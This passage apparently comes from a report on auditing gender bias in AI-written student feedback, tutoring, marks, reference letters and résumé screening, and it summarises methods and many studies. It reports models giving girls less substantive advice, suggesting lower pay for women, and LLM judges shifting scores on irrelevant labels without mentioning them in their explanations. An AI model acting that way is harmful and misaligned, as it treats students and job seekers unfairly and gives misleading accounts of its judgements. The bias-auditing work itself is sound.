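Auditors who want to know which way the tone differs can decide in advance which words to count. Psychologists distinguish communal words, which describe warmth and care, from agentic words, which describe drive and competence. Keita and colleagues used published dictionaries to sort the adjectives in hiring recommendations into warmth, agency and competence, and divided each count by the total number of adjectives. In the invented school comments, this method would probably count "supportive" as a warm word for Emily, but it would not count "effectively" in "works effectively" for James, because it is an adverb.

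A single frequent word can determine the result for a whole word category, so Keita and colleagues repeated every test without "strong". Words copied from the input can also distort the comparison. In their experiment, only the male résumés could contain "strong" as an inserted word. If they had deleted each résumé's words from its own recommendation, "strong" would have been removed from the men's texts but not the women's, creating a false gap, so they deleted the same words from both. As a check, they replaced each female recommendation with a copy of the male one, and the measured gap was exactly zero.

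Dictionaries also give each word a fixed meaning, whatever its context. Cheng and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used "independent" only in descriptions of women. A count of agentic words would score this in women's favour, but Cheng and colleagues argue that it reinforces the stereotype by treating an independent woman as noteworthy. They also found that a published list of stereotypes about Black people matched more words in GPT-3.5's descriptions of white people than in those of Black people.

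The supportiveness score that Du and colleagues used concerns how a comment gives advice:

S = (supportive phrases − controlling phrases) / total words

"You could explore" is supportive because it leaves the choice to the student, while "you must" is controlling. A 100-word comment scores 0.02 whether it has three supportive phrases and one controlling phrase or two supportive phrases and no controlling ones. A higher score does not necessarily mean better feedback, since some students may benefit more from a clear instruction than from an optional suggestion.

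### When one comment leaves out the advice

Consider two invented comments on the same essay:

> This is a strong, thoughtful essay with a clear opening.

> This is a strong, thoughtful essay with a clear opening. In your second paragraph, give an example of a skill that volunteers learn, and explain why employers would value it.

Both comments contain the same praise, but only the longer one includes advice on how to improve. The table shows scores for both comments, with "strong", "thoughtful" and "clear" counted as praise and the instructions "give" and "explain" counted as controlling.

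| Measure | Praise only | Praise and advice |
|---|---|---|
| Praise words | 3 | 3 |
| Praise words as a share of all words | 30% | 10% |
| Supportiveness score | 0 | −0.07 |
| Suggestions for improvement | 0 | 2 |

If a model wrote the short comment for every girl and the long one for every boy, most of these measures would mislead. Going by the share of praise words, girls would seem to receive three times as much praise. "Strong" would have a log-odds ratio of about 1.2 towards girls, although it appears once in every comment. The girls' comments would score higher for supportiveness because they contain no instructions. Embedding distance would show that the comments differ, but not that the girls had lost anything. The word list would provide one good clue, because "example" and "explain" would appear as boys' words, but the vocabulary of real advice varies more from essay to essay.

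This pattern would be feedback withholding, which means giving students less substantive criticism because of the group they seem to belong to. To detect it, an auditor should report comment length and count words per comment as well as per hundred words. The auditor should also count suggestions, recording whether each comment identifies a problem, locates it and explains how to fix it. Tan and colleagues infer feedback withholding from word lists and from reading examples, which is less direct evidence than counting suggestions.

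### People and LLMs as raters

Human raters can recognize sarcasm, faint praise and missing advice, but they are slow and may hold the same stereotypes as the model. Auditors should therefore hide the student's name and pronouns from raters and have at least two people rate each comment separately, so that they can measure agreement. Tan and colleagues classified words by joint discussion, which settles disagreements but does not show how often they occurred.

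An LLM can rate comments much faster than a person can. *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text* (Pauli, Barrett and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to compare pairs of messages, one written for a man and one for a woman. GPT-4o scored each pair from −3 to +3 on 19 qualities, including how direct, polite, affectionate, agentic and communal the language was. It scored each pair twice, with the order of the messages swapped, and the researchers combined the two scores, a and b, as ½(a − b), which cancels any constant preference for the first message.

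Telling the rater who each text was written for can ruin the measurement. Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024), in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, used GPT-4o to look for harmful stereotypes in the replies OpenAI's chatbots gave to users with different names. When they told it which reply had gone to which group, it labelled nearly any difference a harmful stereotype, and often did so again when they swapped the groups. They then hid the groups and asked it which reply would stereotypically go to which group. They subtracted the rate of pairs that reversed the stereotype from the rate of pairs that matched it, so that random differences would cancel out.

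With these precautions, GPT-4o's ratings of gender stereotypes correlated at 0.86 with the average ratings of human judges in a test on 50 pairs of replies. Its judgements of style were much less reliable, so a rater that does well on stereotypes may still be poor at measuring tone. The correlation was only 0.48 for which reply used simpler language, and GPT-4o and the human judges picked the same reply 58% of the time, little better than chance. In one case GPT-4o rated one reply as simpler with 100% certainty, while 55% of people chose the other.

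A rater can sometimes tell the recipient's gender even when the labels are hidden. In the study by Pauli and colleagues, one message that Llama 3.3 wrote for a brother begins "Hey bro". A rater that associates men with directness might then score the rest of the message as more direct than it is. It could also overlook the warmth in a comment to a girl because it treats that warmth as normal. A rater from another company may have the same bias, because LLMs learn from similar text. Eloundou and colleagues tried six Llama and Claude models, and none agreed with people on gender stereotypes more closely than GPT-4o did.

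In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) tested six models from 2024 and 2025 for this kind of bias by attaching invented labels to the pairs of answers and stories they rated. Labelling the author male or female had small and inconsistent effects, but other irrelevant labels had large ones. Swapping the labels "1950" and "2025" on a pair of stories shifted Claude 3 Haiku's rate of choosing the first story by 71 percentage points, and its explanations never mentioned the dates. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) reports severe biases of other kinds in most of the raters it covers, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a strong model from early 2025.

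An auditor can test the rater itself with a small paired-name audit, by having it score the same comments written once about Emily and once about James. Any systematic difference between the scores comes from the rater, and the auditor can compare it with the gap found in the main audit.

### Testing many words at once

If an auditor tests 2,000 words whose underlying frequency does not differ by gender, about 100 will pass the 1.96 threshold by chance. Requiring a word to pass in the same direction for at least two of four models would cut this to about 15, if the models' random variation is independent.

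The Bonferroni correction, which Eloundou and colleagues used, divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of tests. For 2,000 words, the required z rises to about 4.2, so "love", at 3.8, no longer passes. If the auditor had named "love" as the only word to test before collecting the comments, 3.8 would have been more than enough. Keita and colleagues used the less strict Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which is designed to keep the expected share of accepted findings that are false below 5%. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and accepts every result up to the last one whose p-value is no larger than 0.05 × rank / number of tests. "Love" would pass if at least five other words had p-values no larger than its own.

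The same problem arises when an auditor tries several measures and reports the one that shows a gap. Auditors can prevent this by choosing the main measure in advance, or by exploring half the essays and testing the results on the other half. Even with these precautions, a measured difference may be too small for anyone to notice. With 100,000 prompts, Eloundou and colleagues could detect differences of less than one percentage point in how often GPT-4o judged one group's replies to have some feature. They warn that people might not perceive even a split of 53% to 47%.

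## What audits of AI feedback, marks and reference letters have found

In a detailed audit of AI feedback, Tan and colleagues found that telling a language model a student is a girl slightly changes the wording of its feedback on her essay. Giving the model only a girl's name has a smaller and less consistent effect. The finding about names matters more for most teachers, because they are more likely to paste in "Emily" than to type "The student is female".

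### Six hundred essays, with labels and then with names

The 600 essays came from American eighth-graders. Half were letters to a principal about compulsory community service, and half argued that a face-like landform on Mars is natural. Tan and colleagues told four models from 2024 or earlier (GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B) to act as a middle-school English teacher and comment on particular passages to help the student revise. Then they sent the same essays again, adding one sentence about the student.

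In feedback written without a description of the student, 6.079% of the counted words were female-marked, meaning they were among the 20 words most typical of feedback to students labelled female. The female label raised this share by 0.575 percentage points and the male label lowered it by 0.351, so unlabelled feedback was somewhat closer to the feedback for boys. A typical comment to a girl, from Llama 3.1 8B, was "I love your confidence in expressing your opinion!" GPT-3.5 proposed a passage on how volunteering benefits "girls like us". Comments to boys more often asked for evidence from the article or for clearer reasoning.

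The same method gave much larger effects for most other labels. Each row of the table uses its own list of 20 marked words. All figures are percentages of counted words or changes in percentage points.

| Label | Share with no label | Change with the label | Change with the contrasting label | Gap between labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmotivated | 5.80 | +4.26 | Motivated: +0.96 | 3.30 |
| English language learner | 4.91 | +3.83 | None tested | – |
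| Learning disability | 3.26 | +3.33 | None tested | – |
| Below academic standards | 10.61 | +2.37 | Above standards: −4.25 | 6.62 |
| Hispanic | 1.71 | +2.01 | White: +0.31 | 1.70 |
| Black | 1.04 | +1.87 | White: +0.35 | 1.52 |
| Asian | 2.45 | +1.44 | White: +0.32 | 1.11 |
| Female | 6.08 | +0.58 | Male: −0.35 | 0.93 |

The rows are only roughly comparable because the word lists differ, but the female label had the smallest effect of the eight. The gap between the gender labels is nearly as large in percentage points as the gap between Asian and White. But relative to the share with no label, it is only a third as large (15% against 45%), because many female-marked words, such as "consider" and "you", are common in all feedback.

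Tan and colleagues conclude that girls were among the groups who received more praise and less constructive criticism, though their word lists only partly support this. The words more typical of feedback to boys include "specific", "explain", "example" and "detail", which is consistent with models giving girls less advice. But they also include "good" and "interesting", which are praise. The word most typical of feedback to girls is "consider", which usually introduces a suggestion.

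The lists also cast doubt on the idea that the models treated boys as more capable writers. In Tan (2026), *The Linguistic Biases in Personalized Automated Writing Feedback*, the lead researcher describes the feedback to boys as treating the writer as someone who can handle critique. But of the 20 words most typical of feedback to students labelled as below academic standards, five ("try", "explain", "good", "proofread" and "support") were also more typical of feedback to boys, and only one ("instead") of feedback to girls. "Consider" was typical of feedback to both high achievers and girls. Shared vocabulary is weak evidence of what a comment implies, but here it doesn't suggest lower expectations of girls.

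In the last round, the researchers replaced the labels with names such as Emily, Juan and Lakisha. The paper puts the figures in a supplement, so its main text gives no number for the effect of a girl's name. It describes the effects of names in general as often noisy, and as smaller and less consistent than those of labels. Names that were not male modestly increased the use of words typical of feedback to students labelled as unmotivated or as having a learning disability. The main text doesn't mention an increase in the female-marked words.

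The Hechinger Report, a US education news outlet, acknowledges that teachers are unlikely to state a student's race or background in a prompt. The researchers respond that school databases already hold this information and could pass it to a model. If a database supplied gender this way, the results for labels would be the relevant ones.

### When the name, pronoun and school all change

Du and colleagues found a large effect in one model and none in three others. They ran two experiments on six models from 2024 and 2025, using 600 student essays that contained gendered words. In the explicit experiment, they kept the essay the same and changed the prompt. One version said that John had written the essay for "his" assignment at an all-boys school. Another named Emily, used "her" and mentioned an all-girls school, and a third named Alex, used "their" and mentioned a mixed school.

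In the implicit experiment, the prompt gave no information about the student. Instead, the researchers used a list of 192 word pairs to change male words to female ones in 300 essays and female words to male ones in the other 300. The table shows the effect on the feedback as Cohen's d, a standardized measure based here on cosine distance. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

| Model | John vs Emily | John vs Alex | Emily vs Alex | Essay edited, male to female | Essay edited, female to male |
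|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 1.192 | 0.915 | 1.058 | 0.269 | 0.017* |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.618 | 0.558 | 0.680 | 0.283 | 0.004* |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.200 | 0.147 | 0.196 | 0.257 | 0.005* |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.000* | 0.000* | 0.000* | 0.294 | 0.025* |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen | 0.000* | 0.000* | 0.000* | 0.281 | −0.026* |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.000* | 0.000* | 0.000* | 0.288 | −0.001* |

*Not statistically significant.

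In the explicit experiment, Llama, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 mini gave John and Emily detectably different feedback, while both DeepSeek models and Gemini did not. Du and colleagues suggest that the DeepSeek models and Gemini may have guardrails that make them ignore explicit gender information, but the experiment doesn't test this explanation.

It also doesn't show how much of the effect in the other three came from the name. A model might react to "John", to "his" or to the all-boys school, and the design can't separate them. The comparisons with Alex suggest that feedback didn't vary only along a scale from male to female. If the feedback to Alex had fallen midway between the feedback to John and the feedback to Emily, it should have been much closer to each than those two were to each other. But GPT-4o mini's feedback to Emily differed more from its feedback to Alex than from its feedback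 to John.

The statistical test doesn't resolve this, because its null hypothesis is that the labels "John" and "Emily" are interchangeable across the whole pool of comments. Rejecting it shows only that the two sets differ in some way. The distances do make chance an unlikely explanation. When the researchers sent identical prompts twice, the average distance between comments was never more than 0.0003 from the shuffled average. For John and Emily, it was 0.0070 above that average with GPT-5 mini, 0.0164 with GPT-4o mini and 0.0295 with Llama.

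In the implicit experiment, changing male words to female ones affected feedback from all six models, even though fewer than one word in a hundred was gendered. The reverse change had no detectable effect on any of them. Most of the gendered words described people in the essay, such as a friend, a mother or an article's author, so the experiment shows little about how a model treats the student.

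Editing an essay can also introduce errors. In an essay about the Seagoing Cowboys, who looked after livestock shipped to Europe after the Second World War, the edit changed the name to "Seagoing Cowgirls", and GPT-4o mini repeated the phrase in its feedback. Some of the measured distance may therefore come from repeated words or from such errors. Because the two directions used different essays, these problems could also help explain why only one direction had an effect. A better test would make both changes in the same essays and exclude the names of real groups.

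### Warmer for girls, but not clearly more directive

Both audits found that feedback to girls was more personal in style. In the samples that Du and colleagues analysed, GPT-4o mini used words such as "I" and "my" twice as often for Emily as for John (0.16 versus 0.08 times per hundred words), a difference of only about one word in 1,250. Its comments to Emily also contained more exclamations and more remarks about her enthusiasm.

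The audits had conflicting results on whether male or female students get more direct instructions. Du and colleagues report that John received more optional suggestions, such as "You could have used", while Emily received more commands, such as "Avoid overly complex sentences". Tan and colleagues found that the tentative words "consider" and "may" were more typical of feedback to girls, while "try" and "proofread" were more typical of feedback to boys.

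The evidence that girls receive more commands is the weaker of the two. It comes from 50 samples per group, which the researchers drew from comments that already differed clearly. Their measure of supportive phrasing in GPT-4o mini's feedback was 28.0 for John, 27.1 for Emily and 25.5 for Alex. Emily's score was closer to John's than to that of Alex, whose prompt was meant to be neutral. Differences in models and prompts may explain why the audits disagree, but so far only the warmer tone appears in both.

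### AI tutors

Word counts miss some tutoring decisions that can affect a student's learning, such as when to reveal the answer. *EduFair-Bench* (Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI tutors on questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry. The tutors were GPT-5 mini, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, a version of Qwen trained for tutoring, and a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1. Each held a conversation of up to ten turns with a simulated student, always played by Llama 3.1 8B.

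The tutor's prompt stated the student's gender, immigration background, first language or family income, but the student's prompt did not. Another LLM then judged whether the tutor had recognized mistakes, withheld the answer, broken the problem into steps, suggested a usable next step and corrected errors in a suitable tone. Its judgements agreed well with those of three human annotators on 180 tutor turns.

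Gender gaps were generally smaller than those for language and immigration. On a scale from 0 (no consistent difference) to 1, the largest average gap was 0.281, for first language with the DeepSeek tutor in physics. The same tutor had the smallest gender gap, 0.022 in chemistry.

The researchers then replaced the labels with names. GPT-5 mini responded less to names than to labels, which fits the pattern in essay feedback. Llama 3.1 8B, by contrast, had shown little response to labels, but its average effect reached 0.205 in physics when the names differed in both gender and ethnicity. Names that differed in only one of these generally had weaker effects. Effects therefore tend to be smaller with names, but there are exceptions, so a model that passes a test with labels still needs a test with names.

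These averages ignore the direction of each difference, so they don't show whether girls or boys received better tutoring. Chance differences in opposite directions also don't cancel out. If gender had no effect, and a girl's and a boy's conversations received different scores on only 50 questions, the expected average would still be above 0.10, the level that Zhao and colleagues treat as practically meaningful. Some of the smaller averages may therefore be noise.

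In another experiment, the simulated student's prompt specified one gender and the tutor's prompt sometimes specified the other. In 11 of the 15 combinations of tutor and subject, the gaps were larger when the prompts conflicted. For GPT-5 mini in physics, the average gap rose from 0.165 to 0.290. A name can create the same conflict in practice, for example when a teacher's prompt refers to a boy called Ashley and the model treats him as a girl.

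### Marks

There is much less evidence on marks. No published audit appears to have given a current model identical school essays under girls' and boys' names and compared the marks. The closest studies combine gender with other information, test a different characteristic or concern adult researchers.

In *Feedback or Filtering?*, a 2026 conference paper, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V2 and a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 652 short pieces of adolescent writing from 0 to 100, first with no information about the writer and then with a profile. Scores were higher overall with the profile, and Gemini's shift was very large, with an effect size of 1.01. The models' explanations also focused more on grammar and structure and less on emotional expression. But each profile combined gender identity with race, sexual orientation, religion and social class, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of gender.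 Adding any profile may also affect marks differently from changing a girl's profile to a boy's.

*From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025), a review of research on LLMs in education, describes an earlier test in which GPT-3.5 scored identical writing samples paired with different student profiles. Samples scored lower when the profile mentioned a low-income background or an underperforming school. The review reports effects for race and social background but none for gender. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) leaves out demographic labels and varies the writing style instead. It therefore tests for style-related bias that name swaps miss, but doesn't measure the effect of a student's name.

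Both the GPT-3.5 test and *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading* (2026), a study of graduate coursework, found that earlier material in a conversation can affect later marks. The graduate study recommends grading each submission in a separate session and leaves gender to future work.

Tests on academic papers isolate the effect of authors' names, and the results depend on the model. *Does ChatGPT score research quality differently by gender?* (2026) describes an experiment in which Gemini and Llama tended to rate papers higher under male names, while GPT-4o mini and Mistral tended to favour female names, though all the effects were small. The paper also describes an earlier study in which ChatGPT, Gemma and Llama rated papers higher when they were attributed to top male economists rather than top female ones. Famous names signal reputation as well as gender, so the experiment with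 ordinary names is the better guide to schoolwork.

### Predictions from a name alone

In an experiment by Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo, GPT-4o mini predicted higher school maths scores for girls but suggested lower pay for them. The prompt contained only names, so the scores measure the model's expectations, not how it marks work. They may partly reflect real girls' tendency to get better school grades.

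The direction of the gender gap also changed with the question. When the researchers asked GPT-4o mini to predict scores in a national maths competition, it no longer favoured girls in every group. It predicted 1.0 point more for White girls than for White boys, but 1.0 point less for Indian girls than for Indian boys. There was no clear difference for Chinese or Thai names. Asked to rate students' chances of becoming chief executives on a ten-point scale, it rated White girls highest of all groups, 1.1 points above White boys, but rated Chinese and Indian girls slightly below boys from the same groups.

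Llama 3.2 refused most of the questions but did predict competition scores and suggest pay. It predicted that White girls would score 3.2 points lower than White boys in the competition, whereas GPT-4o mini had predicted that they would score higher. Llama 3.2 also suggested paying girls $0.70 to $1.40 an hour less than boys in four of the five ethnic groups, a larger gap than GPT-4o mini's. Lower suggested pay for girls is the more consistent result, but the evidence comes from only two models.

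Ethnicity mattered more than gender in GPT-4o mini's school maths predictions. The predictions averaged 87.8 for boys with Chinese names and 79.2 for boys with Thai names, a gap of 8.6 points. The largest gender gap was 2.0 points. Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo acknowledge that teachers don't grade students on names alone, and propose repeating the experiment with real student writing and a marking rubric.

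### Reference letters

A reference letter is more like a school report than a mark is. The writer gives a model some facts about a person and asks for a favourable description, which leaves the model much freedom over tone. Early tests found the same pattern that psychologists had described in letters written by people. In "Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model" (2023), Wan and colleagues reported gender bias in LLM-written letters.

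Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *What's in a Name?*, followed with three studies of ChatGPT, recording their plans in advance. They first asked for letters under historically male and female American names, using prompts that emphasized achievement, emphasized warmth or were neutral. They then tried longer prompts, and finally repeated prompts with the same names to see how much the bias varied. According to *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a 2025 review, the letters GPT-3.5 wrote for men contained significantly more agentic words, while those for women used communal language. The review also reports that 15 of 16 studies of gender bias in language models found it. Those studies covered many tasks and mostly older models, so the count is weak evidence about letters from a current model.

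A newer test, *Does ChatGPT Show Gender Bias When Drafting Letters of Recommendation* (2026), found much less gender bias. It used ChatGPT-5.0 to write letters for applicants to orthopaedic surgery training, from 30 pairs of prompts that differed only in the applicant's name and pronouns. The paired letters did not differ significantly in length or in four broad measures of language. There were small differences in narrower categories, including pronouns, auxiliary verbs and words about communication or helping others. The researchers say it is unclear whether these would matter to readers.

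This is encouraging, but a test with 30 pairs can reliably detect only a difference of about half a standard deviation or more, and the gender gap in essay feedback could easily be smaller. Comparing many word categories also makes it likely that a few will differ by chance. The newer test used a different profession and different prompts, so it doesn't establish that OpenAI removed the bias between GPT-3.5 and GPT-5. To show that, researchers would have to run the 2024 prompts on both models, with enough letters to detect a small change.

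*Contaminated Collaboration* (2026) suggests that the user's instructions can affect an LLM's writing more than the subject's gender does. In its experiment, an LLM wrote 400 essays about men's biographies and 400 about women's. With a neutral prompt, the average agency score was 0.610 for men and 0.591 for women, a difference that could be due to chance. With a deliberately biased prompt, the score for women fell to 0.288, while the score for men was about the same, at 0.631. A teacher who asks for a letter that stresses a girl's kindness could therefore get a much less agentic letter than the model would write by default.

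### School products, report cards and newer models

Most of these audits sent prompts directly to general-purpose models. Sparks (2026), in *AI Changes Its Feedback on Students' Writing When It Knows Their Race, Gender*, reports that school tools such as MagicSchool and SchoolAI commonly run on the models Tan and colleagues tested. But those tools add their own instructions, which could widen or narrow a gap, and a company can replace the underlying model without changing the product's name.

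Researchers have tested some actual products for bias. Common Sense Media, a US non-profit that reviews technology for children, asked AI teacher assistants for plans to help struggling students. According to Chalkbeat's *AI teacher tools display racial bias when generating student behavior plans* (2025), the assistants recommended more punitive measures for students with names typical of Black Americans and more supportive ones for students they seemed to treat as white. This shows that the race a name suggests can affect what a finished school product writes. *Evaluating an AI Tutor for Bias Across Different Foundation Models* (Vinodh, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) examined how bias in one AI tutor depended on the model behind it. But no published audit appears to isolate the effect of a student's gender on the marks or report comments a school product generates.

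There also appears to be no published audit of full transcripts or report cards like the Emily and James record. Essay feedback is an imperfect substitute. A name might influence a report comment more, because a teacher's short note gives the model less text to discuss than an essay does and leaves it to choose most of the adjectives. But grades and attendance figures are clear facts that could limit how far two comments diverge. Nobody seems to have measured which effect is stronger.

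There also appears to be no published gender audit of school feedback from a model released in 2026. The most recent model in the feedback and tutoring audits is GPT-5 mini, from August 2025. Vohra and Ravikiran's null results with newer models don't fill this gap, because they concern numerical ratings outside education, and the gender differences that audits have found in school feedback are mostly in the wording.

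## What hiring audits have found, and why they disagree

Researchers have audited AI hiring for gender bias far more often than AI marking or feedback, and with newer models. The tasks are similar, since in each the model judges a record of what someone has done. Some hiring audits found that the models favour men, others that they favour women, and a few found almost no difference.

### Audits in which men did better

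Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested three embedding models, which measure how similar texts are rather than write replies. The models compared over 500 public résumés with 500 job descriptions from nine occupations, and the simulation selected the résumés most similar to each description. Résumés with White-associated names were selected significantly more often than those with Black-associated names in 85.1% of tests, while résumés with women's names were selected significantly more often than those with men's names in only 11.1%.

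In Brookings' *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, the models favored men's names in 51.9% of tests and showed no clear difference in 37%. These percentages fit 27 tests, one for each pairing of model and occupation, of which 14 favored men's names and three favored women's. Résumé length and how common the name was in ordinary text also affected selection, so part of the gap may come from something about the names other than gender. The result is now mainly of historical interest, and because embedding models receive no instructions about how to judge a candidate, it is better evidence about résumé search engines than about chatbots.

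Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025), in *Who Gets the Callback?*, tested mid-sized, publicly downloadable LLMs that write replies. For each of 332,044 real job advertisements from a government portal in India, they asked a model whether an equally qualified man or woman should get the interview. eWeek reports that they ran more than 40 million simulations. Most of the models favoured men, especially for better-paid jobs, but the results varied widely. Ministral chose the woman 1.4% of the time and Gemma 87.3%.

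Those extremes partly reflect the design. The models saw an advertisement but no résumés, so they had only gender to choose by. A recruiter's prompt would contain much more, and the experiment doesn't show how often gender would outweigh a difference in qualifications.

### Audits in which women did better

An, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, had five LLMs, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, score about 361,000 résumés for entry-level jobs, with the candidates' gender and race assigned at random. Women scored higher than men with similar experience, education and skills, but Black men scored lower than comparable candidates. These differences would change a candidate's chance of being hired by roughly 1 to 3 percentage points at a given cut-off. VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), a summary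 of the same research, argues that employers need to examine gender and race together.

An and colleagues agree with Wilson and Caliskan on that point, despite their opposite findings on gender overall. In the embedding study, Black men were at a disadvantage in up to 100% of tests. An audit that reports only averages for women and men can miss this, and its result will depend partly on the mix of races in its list of names.

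In Rozado's paired-CV experiment, all 22 models favoured women. Across 70 professions, they picked the woman 56.9% of the time. Their tendency to pick the candidate listed first probably hid some of this preference. If position alone decided 27% of the choices and had no effect on the rest, the first candidate would win 63.5% overall, as Rozado found. Women would have won half of that 27%, so they would have had to win about 59% of the rest to reach 56.9% overall.

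The closest comparison between models comes from *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), in which 13 models made yes-or-no decisions on candidates one at a time. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of yes decisions was 1.92 percentage points higher for men than for women. Ten models favoured women, by between 0.18 points (Gemma 4 31B) and 5.80 points (Claude 3 Haiku). Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.4 mini showed no detectable gap.

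These gaps come from a small minority of decisions. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 1,750 pairs favoured the man and 827 favoured the woman. The difference of 923 pairs is 1.92% of the total, which implies about 48,000 pairs, so the model gave both candidates the same answer about 95% of the time. An audit of that size can detect gaps of about a fifth of a percentage point, so a statistically significant gap can be tiny. The school-district audit by Gaebler and colleagues also found that models slightly favoured women.

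### Six newer models and 98 occupations

*Automating inequality?*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) on 16 November 2026, suggests how some of these results could fit together. It grew out of a project at Bocconi University in Milan. Elass (2024) registered the plan in May of that year, in *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination*. The researchers would tell a model that a job seeker was a woman, that the job seeker was a man, or neither. Later that year, Elass, Germain Gauthier, Debora Nozza and Paola Profeta presented a working version in which LLMs wrote CVs, screened them and recommended pay.

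*Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian trade-press account, describes a published study of six models: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT 5.4, Grok 4.1, DeepSeek 3.2, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large 3. The models first wrote 35,280 résumés for 98 US occupations, or 60 per model in each occupation. The researchers varied only the job seeker's gender, then had the models score the candidates and suggest salaries.

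The résumés for women already emphasized friendliness, helping colleagues and taking on extra duties more often than those for men, and these seldom lead to promotion. The researchers removed names, pronouns and other direct references to gender, then trained a separate program to guess from the remaining words whether a résumé was for a woman or a man. It was right 81% of the time, whereas random guessing would be right 50% of the time with equal numbers of each.

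Removing the name from an AI-written résumé therefore leaves a strong gender signal in the text. The models in this experiment wrote the résumés after reading whether the job seeker was a woman or a man. Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) points out that the 81% doesn't measure how easily a program could identify the gender of someone who wrote their own résumé.

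On average across all occupations, the models gave women and men nearly the same scores. But women scored about 2.7% lower than men in occupations where they hold no more than 10% of jobs, and higher by about the same amount where they hold more than 80%.

A woman's lower score could come from the wording of her résumé or from the way the model judged it. To separate the two, let S(r, g) be the average score of résumés written for gender r when the model believes the candidate has gender g. The total gap is then

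S(F, F) − S(M, M) = [S(F, F) − S(F, M)] + [S(F, M) − S(M, M)]

The first bracket compares the same résumé under two genders, so it measures bias in the judging. The second compares women's and men's résumés under the same gender, so it measures the effect of the wording. The researchers found both effects. A woman in a male-dominated field could lose marks because a model had described her less favourably, and lose more because her résumé was presented as a woman's.

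The researchers also simulated a first round of hiring. In occupations where fewer than 10% of workers are women, women passed the first filter 4.8 percentage points less often than men. A small gap in scores can have this effect because many candidates score close to the cut-off. If scores follow a bell curve and half the candidates pass, a gap of only 0.12 standard deviations produces a 4.8-point difference. A difference of this size matters more when fewer candidates pass. A drop from 52% to 47% would remove about one in ten of the women who would otherwise have passed, while a drop from 12% to 7% would remove about two in five.

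Pay recommendations followed a different pattern. When told the candidate's gender, the models recommended 1.6% less for women on average, or about $79 on a monthly salary of $5,000. In occupations with especially wide pay gaps between men and women, the difference reached about $186. A woman looking for work might take the suggested figure as objective and ask for less at interview, without knowing that the model would have suggested more for a man.

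In SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), Carlos Carrasco Farré, a professor of AI at Toulouse Business School, calls these differences small and notes that 1.6% is far below the real pay gap. But Carrasco Farré argues that they could add up to a large effect if software applied them to thousands or millions of applications. That would depend on employers basing their decisions on the scores. All the results come from controlled experiments in English, and nobody followed real applicants to see whether they were hired.

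### What happened when the researchers changed the instructions

Asking the models to be gender-neutral made almost no difference, but asking them to favour women raised women's scores by more than 20%, several times the gap the instruction might have been meant to correct. Women's scores rose regardless of occupation, so women would have gained even in jobs where they already had the advantage. Carrasco Farré says that many companies rely on instructions of this kind.

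Giving the models detailed information about the candidate's education and experience worked better for writing résumés. The women's and men's résumés became more alike, probably because the models had less to invent. But the bias in scoring remained, so an employer who checked only the text of the résumés might wrongly conclude that more detail had solved the problem.

### How opposite gaps average to zero

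Two occupations are enough to show how arithmetic produces the near-zero average in the PNAS study. The scores below are invented, but each gap is 2.7% of the higher score, as in the study.

| Occupation | Women's average score | Men's average score | Women minus men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrician | 72 | 74 | −2 |
| Nursery teacher | 74 | 72 | +2 |
| Both, in equal numbers | 73 | 73 | 0 |

An audit that reported only the bottom row would find no bias, although the model treats the genders differently in both jobs. The overall gap is a weighted average,

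Δ = Σₖ wₖΔₖ

where Δₖ is the gap in occupation k and wₖ is that occupation's share of the résumés. If 80% of the résumés are for electricians, Δ is −1.2 and the model seems to favour men. If 80% are for nursery teachers, Δ is +1.2 and the same model seems to favour women. Two careful auditors could publish opposite findings about one model because they had chosen different jobs.

Averaging has also hidden disparities in a real hiring product, though by race rather than gender. *AI hiring tool disproportionately screened out Asian applicants, study finds* (General, 2026) describes a Stanford-led study of assessments on the pymetrics platform. Earlier audits had combined outcomes across jobs and found no significant racial disparities. The new study compared selection rates for each position and found that about 29,000 more applications from Asian candidates would have advanced if they had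 matched the rate of the most-selected group for the position.

### How much of the disagreement occupation explains

Carrasco Farré suggests that earlier studies contradicted each other because gaps favouring women in some occupations cancelled out gaps favouring men in others. Plotting each occupation's gap in favour of women against the share of its workers who are women can test this. If a model reproduces the existing division of labour, the points slope upwards, from a disadvantage for women in male-dominated jobs to an advantage in female-dominated ones. If a model favours women equally everywhere, the points lie on a flat line above zero. A model can also combine the slope with an overall preference for women or men, which raises or lowers the whole line.

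The PNAS study found that results were less favourable to women in male-dominated occupations and more favourable in female-associated ones, with an average gender gap near zero. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi found the same pattern in their models' callbacks, but most of those models favoured men overall.

Other audits found an advantage for women that didn't reverse. An and colleagues report that their results held across job positions, and Rozado found a preference for women across 70 professions. Cruz, Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa (2026) tested more than 14,000 synthetic CVs in six occupational categories. They found that women had the advantage for chief financial officer, although men usually hold that job and a model that merely mirrored the labour market would have favoured them.

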